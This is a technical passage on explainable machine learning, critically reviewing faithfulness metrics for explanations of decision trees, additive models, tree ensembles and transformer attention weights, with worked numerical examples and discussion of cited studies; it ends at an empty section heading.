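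Even small trees can be redundant. In a 43-node tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the paths were redundant, and on average 45% of the features on those paths were unnecessary. In the 4,857-node letter recognition tree, only 6% of paths were redundant. The 2022 paper also examined published trees from algorithms that search for the best balance of accuracy and size, and found that 55% to 75% of their paths were redundant. One path in such a tree tested five features when two were enough. In a much deeper tree for thyroid data, built with Incremental Tree Induction, a path of 40 tests needed only five or six features, though this algorithm often tests the same feature several times along a path.

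Izza and colleagues argue that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They worry, for example, that an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. But their results weaken the argument, because removing the unnecessary conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one program and 0.29 seconds for the other. (Finding the smallest possible set of conditions, rather than one that cannot be shortened further, is NP-hard.) A short explanation is therefore available, although a reader may not find it just by looking at the path.

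A path with redundant conditions is still an accurate record of what the tree did. A test of explanation metrics could therefore reasonably use either the conditions the tree tested or the conditions that were enough to determine the output as the true explanation.

### An exact path with a deletion score of zero

One tree that computes "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" tests $x_1$ first and outputs 0 if $x_1$ is 0. Otherwise it tests $x_2$ and outputs 1 only if $x_2$ is 1. For the input (0, 0), the tree never tests $x_2$, so the path is the single condition $x_1=0$, which is not redundant.

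| Change to the input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ becomes 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ becomes 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both become 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

Suppose a deletion-based metric replaces each removed feature with 1. Removing $x_1$ leaves the output at 0, so the exact path gets a comprehensiveness score of zero, the same score as a feature the model ignores. The path does well on sufficiency, because keeping $x_1$ and changing $x_2$ also leaves the output at 0. But $x_2$ alone does equally well, even though the tree did not test it. Shapley values with (1, 1) as the reference point divide the credit equally between the two features.

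These scores all correctly describe the function, which treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically. Another tree could compute the same function by testing $x_2$ first, and its path for this input would be $x_2=0$. A metric that uses only the model's outputs must give both trees the same scores, so it cannot identify which path a tree followed. Izza and colleagues account for this by distinguishing explanations restricted to the path from those that may use any feature. If any feature is allowed, $x_2=0$ is as good an explanation as $x_1=0$.

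Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings were known. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each set. Each prediction used at most ten features, and the researchers knew which ones. They then measured recall, the share of those features that an explanation of up to ten words included.

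"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with several methods, including a greedy procedure that removed the words that contributed most to the predicted class until the prediction changed or it had removed ten. On logistic regression, the greedy procedure's recall was comparable to that of a method that approximates the classifier with a smooth function and ranks words by the gradient. It did much worse on decision trees, because changing one feature at a time often had no effect on the prediction. LIME's recall was above 90% for both model classes on both sets of reviews.

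LIME can succeed here because it removes many words at once. Suppose a tree labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or, failing that, "excellent". If a review contains both words, removing either one doesn't change the label. But some of LIME's copies of the review, which have words removed at random, contain neither word. The tree labels these negative, so LIME gives both words weight.

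However, LIME gives the two words equal weight, even though the path for this review tests only "superb". Extra words do not lower recall, so the explanation would still score 100%. LIME also varies only the words a review contains, so it cannot identify tests that depend on a word being absent. Paths through text trees are likely to include many such tests, so the high recall suggests the correct lists mostly left them out. The experiment is good evidence that LIME finds the words in a review that a small tree uses, but it does not measure how many irrelevant words LIME adds.

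### Four metrics on images of shapes

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees to test metrics of fidelity, their word for faithfulness. They reasoned that because a tree is transparent, an explanation taken directly from it has perfect fidelity, so a sound metric should give it a perfect score.

They used two sets of 52,000 synthetic images, each 128 by 128 pixels, with circles, squares and crosses of random sizes in random positions. The background was black in one set and textured in the other. The trees had to predict a number calculated from how many shapes of each kind appeared:

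$$y=\tfrac12\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{circles}}\big)+\tfrac14\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{squares}}\big)+\tfrac16\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{crosses}}\big)$$

For each set, the researchers trained one tree on 50,000 images, using each pixel as a feature and setting no limit on depth. The trees were not very accurate, with average errors of 0.265 and 0.256, but a faithful explanation should describe a bad model just as well as a good one. To explain a prediction, they gave importance only to the pixels tested on its path through the tree. They calculated how much importance each pixel received using impurity, which measures how mixed the training labels are at a node.

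They scored these explanations on the other 2,000 images with four metrics: infidelity, faithfulness correlation, region perturbation (also called AOPC) and faithfulness estimate. Like faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate is a correlation, but it changes one region at a time.

| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
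| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Infidelity also ranged from 0 to 481 across images with black backgrounds and from about 3 to 47.8 billion across those with textured ones. Region perturbation rose slightly on textured backgrounds, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that all four metrics gave worse results there.

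They conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, and they attribute much of this to out-of-distribution inputs. If an image has a black background, blacking out part of it produces an image that could have been in the training data, but a black patch on a texture produces one unlike anything the tree was trained on. They also point out that many classifiers have a catch-all class for inputs that don't fit the others. Damaging an input from that class usually leaves its classification unchanged, so deletion reveals little about why it was classified that way.

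### Whether the explanations were perfect

The list of pixels on a path is exact, but the importance attached to each pixel is not. The usual measure of impurity for classification, Gini impurity, is

$$I=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of training examples at the node that belong to class $i$. A test's importance is the size of the change in impurity from before the test to after it, along the path. This depends on the training data as well as on the function that the tree computes.

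The AND tree shows how much the training data can affect a feature's importance. For the input (1, 1), the path tests both features. The table gives their importance when two different training sets of 100 examples produce the same tree.

| Number of examples at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 25, 25, 5, 45 | 0.315 | 0.18 |

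In the first case $x_2$ is four times as important as $x_1$, and in the second $x_1$ is more important. Yet the two trees are identical, and setting either feature to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. A metric that tests the function therefore provides no basis for either ranking.

A path is also not a sum of contributions, which is what infidelity and faithfulness correlation test for. In the AND tree at (1, 1), changing either feature lowers the output by 1, and changing both also lowers it by 1, so no pair of additive contributions can predict all three results. The impurity weights also have no sign, so they cannot indicate whether changing a pixel would raise or lower the prediction, and that direction strongly affects a correlation.

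The huge infidelity scores probably come from a mismatch of units. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its pixel to predict the change in the output, but impurity weights aren't designed to convert pixel values into outputs. The target and the tree's outputs always lie between −11/12 and 11/12, so changing an image can move the output by at most about 1.83, which contributes at most 3.4 once squared. For infidelity to reach 47.8 billion, the change predicted from the attributions must have exceeded 200,000. The mismatch has much less effect on a black background, where replacing a pixel with black usually changes nothing.

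The region perturbation score need not reach 1 either, because it averages the fall in the output. If the output for an image starts at 0.5, drops to 0 at the first replacement and stays there, the score is below 0.5, even though the ranking could hardly be better. A result of 0.219 is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score for the same pixels in random order, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do not report.

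The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that the raw scores are a poor guide to faithfulness, but not the stronger claim that the metrics misjudged perfect explanations. The same explanations of the same images scored 0.787 on one metric and 0.219 on another, though the researchers treated 1 as perfect for both. Someone with only one of these numbers could not tell whether to accept the explanations. Comparing scores between datasets is also unsafe, because faithfulness correlation fell from 0.787 to 0.298 when the background changed, even though the explanation method was the same.

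Out-of-distribution inputs may have contributed to that fall, but the experiment did not isolate their effect. Each set of images had its own tree, and blacking out a textured region changes far more pixel values than blacking out one that is already mostly black. Trees also respond to out-of-distribution images differently from neural networks. A tree's output stays the same as long as the conditions on the decision path still hold, however much the other pixels change.

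### Sensitivity metrics and random explanations

In a follow-up, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested two metrics of how steady an explanation is. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation $\phi$ when the input moves by less than a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\text{maximum sensitivity}=\max_{\|x'-x\|<\epsilon}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

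Average sensitivity is the mean change over randomly chosen inputs within the same distance. Lower values mean a steadier explanation.

The first test used explanations from a tree trained on the textured images, weighted by impurity as before. Maximum sensitivity and average sensitivity were both 0.000, the perfect score that the researchers expected. The second test replaced the explanations with random noise and the model's predictions with random numbers. The researchers expected a score of 1, but maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They concluded that the metrics recognise stable explanations but fail to reject random ones.

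The first result is expected for a tree, because a small change to the input that crosses no threshold changes neither the path nor the explanation. But a low score is not evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation that is the same for every input would also score 0.

The second result is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is a distance with no upper limit, and its definition does not imply that noise should score 1. For images of this size, two independent samples of the noise would be about $\sqrt{2\times16{,}384}$, or 181, apart, so a score of 0.011 is surprisingly low. The software may have rescaled the distances, since dividing 181 by the number of pixels gives 0.011. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead attribute the low score to the restriction to nearby inputs, but fresh noise should differ just as much between two similar images as between two very different ones.

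The metrics did rank the tree's explanations above the noise, but someone who saw only the 0.011 could mistake it for an excellent score.

The tree in this experiment had 64,337 nodes and a reported depth of 3,064. A binary tree of that size has 32,169 leaves, so each leaf has fewer than two training images on average. A balanced tree with the same number of nodes would be about 15 levels deep. At the reported depth, a single prediction could require thousands of comparisons, each involving one pixel that has no meaning on its own, so no person could simulate the model. The tree is transparent only in that a program can list the pixels on each path. This gives researchers a known answer to test a metric against, but it does not make the tree interpretable.

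### Calculating a perturbation metric exactly

Metrics that use random perturbations have another source of error, because they usually estimate an average from a limited number of samples. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, removed this error for trees. Their metric starts from the squared prediction gap:

$$\text{PG}^2(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x')-f(x))^2\big]$$

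Here $x'$ is the input with independent random noise added to the features in $S$. To score a ranking, they compute the gap for the top feature, the top two, and so on until $S$ contains every feature, then average the results. They call this average PGI squared. A higher value means the ranking puts influential features first.

A single tree can only output the values $y_v$ of its leaves, so the expectation becomes a short sum:

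$$\text{PG}^2(x,S)=\sum_{\text{leaves }v}\Pr(x'\text{ reaches }v)\,\big(y_v-f(x)\big)^2$$

Each leaf corresponds to one range for every feature on its path. Because the noise is independent, the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the probabilities that each feature falls in its range.

For example, suppose a tree outputs 10 if $x_1$ is below 2 and 14 otherwise. The input has $x_1=1$, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The noise pushes $x_1$ over the threshold with probability 0.159, and the output then changes by 4. The squared prediction gap is 0.159 × 4², or about 2.54.

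For an ensemble whose output is the sum of many trees, the calculation requires the probability of reaching each pair of leaves, and its running time grows with the square of the total number of nodes. An older metric, PGI, uses the absolute change in output instead of its square. Squaring the change allows Gajewski and colleagues to expand the expectation into these probabilities.

Given the same running time as the exact calculation, ordinary random sampling had an average error of 12% to 16% for single trees on data about wine quality and Californian house prices, and 6% to 9% on data about the progress of Parkinson's disease. For ensembles of up to 40 trees, the error was 1% to 2%, and a method that spreads its samples more evenly reduced it to 0.4% or less. Exact calculation is therefore most useful for small models, or when a comparison depends on very small differences.

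The score is still hard to interpret because it depends on how close the input is to a threshold, relative to a noise level that someone has to choose. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold would be ten standard deviations away and the squared prediction gap would be practically zero, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the tree uses.

Gajewski and colleagues also used the squared prediction gap to build rankings, adding at each step whichever feature increased it most. For the wine ensemble, the top feature matched SHAP's for 13% of wines when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and for 39% when the standard deviation was 1. These rankings almost always had a higher average PGI squared than SHAP's, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed them to maximise it.

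Other tests were less favourable to the new rankings. When the researchers trained new models without the top-ranked features and measured the loss of accuracy, SHAP's rankings did better. When they kept the original model and replaced those features with random values, the two methods did about equally well on the wine and Parkinson's data, and the new rankings did better on house prices if they used small amounts of noise. SHAP's advantage in the retraining test does not prove that it is more faithful, because retraining measures how useful a feature is to a new model, which may differ from how heavily the original model relied on it.

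Exact calculation also doesn't solve the AND tree's problem. At the input (0, 0), adding noise to $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone never changes the output, and adding noise to both has the same effect in either order. A ranking that puts $x_1$ first therefore ties exactly with one that puts $x_2$ first, although the tree tested only $x_1$.

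## Additive models and tree ensembles: between readable and opaque

Linear models and single trees are often too simple to predict well, so people extend linear models into additive models and combine trees into ensembles. A person can still read an additive model from its graphs, but a tree ensemble is much harder to follow, even if each tree is small.

### Reading a prediction from curves

For a yes-or-no outcome, a generalized additive model has the form

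$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

For regression, the sum is itself the output. The traditional choice for each $f_i$ is a spline, a smooth curve that joins several polynomial pieces. A neural additive model uses a separate small neural network for each feature. An explainable boosting machine builds each curve from many small trees, and it can also include terms for pairs of features:

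$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

$P$ is the set of feature pairs in the model. Each $f_i$ can be plotted as a line, and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map with one feature on each axis.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within a month. The patient is 72, has a systolic blood pressure of 95 and has been admitted three times before. A doctor looks up each value on its graph and adds the results.

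| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 |
| Age of 72 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure of 95 | 0.5 |
| Three earlier admissions | 0.9 |
| Age of 72 with blood pressure of 95 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 |

Log-odds of 0.6 correspond to a probability of 0.646. The doctor can also work out what the model would predict if the blood pressure were 120. If the blood pressure curve is at −0.3 there and the heat map is at 0, the total falls to −0.6 and the probability to 0.354.

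The pair term makes the model harder to summarise. Its 0.4 belongs to age and blood pressure jointly, so an attribution that gives each feature one number has to divide it between them somehow. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 30 features has 30 curves but up to 435 heat maps, so it stays readable only if it keeps just a few of the heat maps.

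### Why a vote is harder to read than a tree

An explainable boosting machine may contain thousands of trees, but each tree uses only one feature or one pair of features. Suppose one tree adds 1 to the log-odds for patients over 50, and another adds 0.5 for patients over 70. Together they contribute 0 up to age 50, 1 from 51 to 70, and 1.5 above that. Adding more trees that test only age would still produce a single curve, with more steps.

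Each tree in a random forest can test several features, so the forest can't be reduced to a separate curve for each feature. Suppose 58 of 100 trees vote that the patient will be readmitted. Each tree's path shows why that tree voted as it did, but no single path explains the majority. Lower blood pressure might switch some votes to no and others to yes, and a net loss of nine yes votes would reverse the result. The paths of any 51 trees that voted yes guarantee the outcome if all their conditions hold. But with six tests per path, that is up to 306 conditions, which might involve nearly every feature.

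### Two ways to generalise a linear model

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz examines what people can still understand as models become more flexible. In a linear model, a given change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves near one input knows how it behaves near all of them. In an additive model, the effect of ten more years of age depends on the starting age, so the user needs the whole curve for age, but that effect still doesn't depend on the other features.

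Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, give up that independence but use simpler pieces. The basic piece is a hinge, which is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. MARS adds up hinges and products of hinges, such as

$$0.02\times\max(0,\ \text{age}-60)\times\max(0,\ 100-\text{blood pressure})$$

This term is zero unless the patient is over 60 and has a blood pressure below 100. For the patient above, it equals 0.02 × 12 × 5 = 1.2. A user can group the terms of a MARS model by the features they contain and plot those with one or two features. If no term has more than two features, the model has the same overall form as an explainable boosting machine with pairwise terms.

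MARS and additive models therefore generalise linear models in different directions, and neither is simply less readable than the other. Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves and more complicated interactions. A model can be simple in one of these respects and complicated in another. A small decision tree may combine four or five features, more than anyone can plot, yet remain easy to follow because the reader checks one simple condition at a time. Räz concludes that no single scale of interpretability covers all these models, though one can state clearly what a person can understand about each.

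### Interpretability as computing cost

A different approach measures how much work a computer needs to answer questions about a prediction. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The editor could explain the decision in three ways:

- The software would accept the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This is the smallest change that flips the output.
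- The software rejects any paper longer than ten pages in type smaller than 11 points. This is a sufficient set of features, one that fixes the output whatever the others are.
- The software accepts only one in 20 papers that do not cite the journal. This comes from counting completions, the inputs that share some fixed features and lead to a given output.

Barceló and colleagues call one model class more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question is in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. Complexity classes group problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model. The researchers compared linear classifiers, multilayer neural networks and decision diagrams, all with yes-or-no features. Decision diagrams are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

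| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, so a computer can usually do it in practice. NP-complete problems, which are NP-hard, have no known polynomial method. Most researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder than both.

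These results support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they do not settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable. Linear classifiers do better than trees on sufficient sets because their features have a fixed order of importance. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $5x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4$ is at least 6, and all four features are 1. To find a smallest sufficient set, one keeps the features with the largest weights and assumes the rest could be 0. Keeping $x_1$ guarantees a sum of only 5, but keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees 8, so two features are enough. The same order gives the smallest change that flips the output. Setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves 6, and setting $x_2$ to 0 as well leaves 3, which is below the threshold.

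Trees have no such order. A sufficient set has to rule out every path to the other output, and the paths that different features rule out may overlap. The feature that rules out the most paths may not belong to the smallest set.

Counting the inputs that produce a given output is easy for trees because their leaves do not overlap. With $n$ yes-or-no features, a leaf reached after $k$ tests covers exactly $2^{n-k}$ inputs, so a program only has to add these numbers for the leaves with that output. In the linear example, 8 of the 16 possible inputs reach the threshold, but finding that number requires knowing which combinations of weights add up to at least 6, not just the order of the weights.

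Trees' advantage in counting is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep track of how many combinations produce each total. With 50 features and weights from 1 to 10, it tracks at most 501 totals instead of about $10^{15}$ combinations. Counting is therefore feasible for scoring systems like the one for sleep apnea. Barceló and colleagues also show that fast approximate counting is possible for linear classifiers with any weights but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

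*Even-if Explanations* (2024) addresses another question, how many features could change at once without changing the output. This problem is solvable in polynomial time for decision diagrams and linear classifiers but is NP-complete for multilayer networks.

### Ensembles and additive models

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* A computer can find the smallest change, check whether a set is sufficient, count completions and calculate Shapley values for a single decision tree in polynomial time. All four tasks become computationally hard for an ensemble of trees.

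Limiting the number of trees makes these problems manageable again, because a program can then check every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, while a hundred trees with only eight leaves each have about $2\times10^{90}$. Making the trees smaller does not help in general. Trees with a single test each are an exception for some questions, because their sum is an additive model.

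Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. In an ensemble of just two, finding the smallest change and checking a sufficient set both become hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Two linear models can express this problem. If the target is 16, one model accepts totals of at least 16 and the other accepts totals of at most 16, so both accept an input only if its weights add up to exactly 16.

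The hardness result on Shapley values concerns the class that wins the trees' vote. It does not conflict with TreeSHAP, which quickly computes Shapley values for the trees' combined score. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the separate Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can process one tree at a time. This shortcut does not work for a vote with a cut-off, because such a vote is not a sum.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found the same divide in additive models. If each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for regression but is #P-complete for the predicted class. Finding the smallest changes and smallest sufficient sets is also easy with such features, however the curves are produced. The method is the same as for linear classifiers, except that a feature's importance depends on how far its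 curve could move the total from its present value.

With continuous features, the program must find the highest and lowest points of each curve, which is easy for splines but can be hard for neural networks. The paper also proves that this search is hard for explainable boosting machines, but that should rarely matter in practice. Developers often sort values into bins before training, which gives each feature a fixed set of values. Even without bins, ordinary trees that compare one feature with thresholds produce a curve with at most one more step than there are thresholds, so a program could check every step. The hardness result presumably depends on a more general kind of tree.

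These proofs cover only models without pair terms. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) takes up interactions in neural additive models.

### Cheap computation and human understanding

A computer can answer some questions about a model easily even when a person can't understand the model. For example, a program can quickly find the smallest sufficient set for a linear text classifier, but that set might contain hundreds of words. A program can also count completions in a tree with 60,000 nodes, which is too large for anyone to read.

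A model can be easy to read even if its class is computationally hard to explain. The hardness result for pairs of linear models concerns how the work grows as models get larger, so it doesn't apply to one small example. Two scoring systems with five yes-or-no questions each have at most 1,024 combinations of answers, so a computer could check them all instantly, and a doctor could use both systems without trouble. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones on computational grounds, but a reader might well prefer ten short trees to three with 50 leaves each.

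Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They do not present the amount of computation required as the definitive meaning of interpretability, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions chosen. Their definition is more useful for deciding which explanations a program can deliver with a guarantee than for judging whether people understand them, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

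### The case for using interpretable models

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision could seriously harm someone, developers should build an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users may not know which ones.

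An explanation may predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule based on race. A judge who read that explanation would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

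Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find data errors and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance much more than switching algorithms did.

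Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It may use more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
3. anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. It is also easy to see what the three rules leave out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

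The argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. An explanation of one output can be exact without replacing the model. For example, exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble are the correct answer to a precise question about its score. They are not wrong in the way that the rule about race is wrong. They do not show how the trees reached the score, however, and Rudin would call them a useful summary of the model's predictions instead of an explanation.

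Critics of Rudin usually reply that interpretable models may be less accurate, and that a less accurate medical model could harm patients. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. COMPAS is not a machine learning model, so a three-rule model that matches its accuracy is only weak evidence that interpretable models can match the best opaque ones. However, Rudin also cites other studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

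### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, all real and tabular. It tests nine methods for regression and seven for classification, with four methods in both groups. It limits decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

In regression, explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), additive neural networks and linear models with polynomial terms. Ordinary linear models were among the weakest. In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them clearly.

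The classification results fit Rudin's view that the choice of algorithm often matters little for tabular data, but the regression results show that using only the simplest models can reduce accuracy. Pair terms may account for part of the difference. An earlier study found that additive neural networks could outperform explainable boosting machines. Billa and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to that study allowing no pair terms in the boosting machines. If they are right, explainable boosting machines get some of their accuracy from pair terms, which also make them harder to read.

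Billa and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones, because it did not include random forests, boosted trees or ordinary neural networks. They do cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on additive models, as strong evidence that there is no necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues counted nonzero weights in linear models and nodes in trees, but did not measure how well people understood the models. They considered the counts comparable only within each family.

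They did find that an algorithm that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long to train as the standard method. Its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate.

### LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets

A developer who chooses a tree ensemble still needs a way to grade its explanations. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (a popular kind of boosted tree ensemble) on 32 classification datasets. They explained selected predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in the output as that feature's attribution.

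One of their metrics was faithfulness estimate, the correlation also used in the tests on images of shapes. They grouped the results by each model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. They also separated predictions that all three models got right from those that all three got wrong. The table gives the range of the group averages, where 1 is the best possible score.

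| Explanation method | Average faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 |

Feature ablation often scored close to 1 on individual datasets. Pereira and colleagues point out that the method and the metric change the input in similar ways, which can raise the correlation. If both used the same replacement values and changed one feature at a time, they would calculate the same numbers, and the score would be exactly 1 unless every feature changed the model's output by the same amount.

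A small ensemble shows how misleading this can be. One tree outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and another outputs 0.1 if $x_3$ is 1. The model adds the two outputs, so the input (1, 1, 1) gives 1.1. The table shows the result of replacing features with 0.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Correlation with single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after a single deletion | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | |
| Feature ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
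| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 |

Feature ablation gets a perfect score although it assigns no credit to the two features that produce almost all of the output, while Shapley values get the worst possible score because they credit those features. Deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ together would lower the output by 1, but a metric that deletes one feature at a time does not measure this drop.

Pereira and colleagues also used selectivity, which removes features cumulatively, as AOPC does. The three methods almost tied on this metric, where lower is better. For correctly classified examples from models with F1-scores between 70% and 75%, the averages were 0.488 for feature ablation, 0.495 for LIME and 0.500 for Kernel SHAP. Feature ablation's large lead on the other metric is therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness in general.

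LIME's explanations usually changed the least when the input changed slightly, but their faithfulness scores were low. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP may have performed below their potential because they used only 200 altered copies of each input. One dataset had 1,776 features, and 200 copies are too few to determine that many separate attributions.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that a dataset's complexity affects explanations more than the model's accuracy does. Their strongest correlation, 0.71, is between the number of features and how widely an explanation spreads importance among them. But that measure's maximum is the logarithm of the number of features, so some correlation would be likely even if the explanations were equally good.

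The published tables combine logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost within each F1 band, and different bands contain different datasets. The tables therefore cannot show whether a metric is more reliable for one model class than another. Separate results for logistic regression would have been especially useful, because its known contributions could have been used to check both the explanations and their scores.

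## Attention weights as explanations of transformers

A transformer is even harder to interpret than a tree ensemble, but it computes attention weights for every input, and these look like ready-made feature attributions. Many researchers have therefore presented them as explanations, usually by colouring the words with the highest weights. The weights describe one step of the model's calculation exactly, but how much they reveal about the output depends on the other steps.

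### One attention head, step by step

A transformer stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head updates these vectors with information from other positions. It first multiplies every vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it then takes four steps:

1. Take the dot product of that position's query with every key, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
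2. Divide each result by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key.
3. Apply the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

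$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is the value at position $j$ after one more matrix multiplication.

Suppose a head updates the vector for "film" in the phrase "a dull film". The query for "film" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys for the three words are (2, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 2 and 0. The keys have four entries, so the head divides these by $\sqrt4$ to get scores of 2, 1 and 0. The values have only two entries, to keep the example short.

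| Word | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight times value | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| dull | 1 | 0.245 | (−3, 4) | (−0.73, 0.98) | 1.22 |
| film | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |

The head's output is the sum of the fifth column, (−0.67, 1.07).

The weights look like importance scores because they are positive, add up to 1 and multiply each word's value vector. If these vectors all had the same length, the weights would rank the words' contributions correctly. In this example, "A" gets two thirds of the weight, but "dull" contributes about 18 times as much as "A".

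### Between the weights and the output

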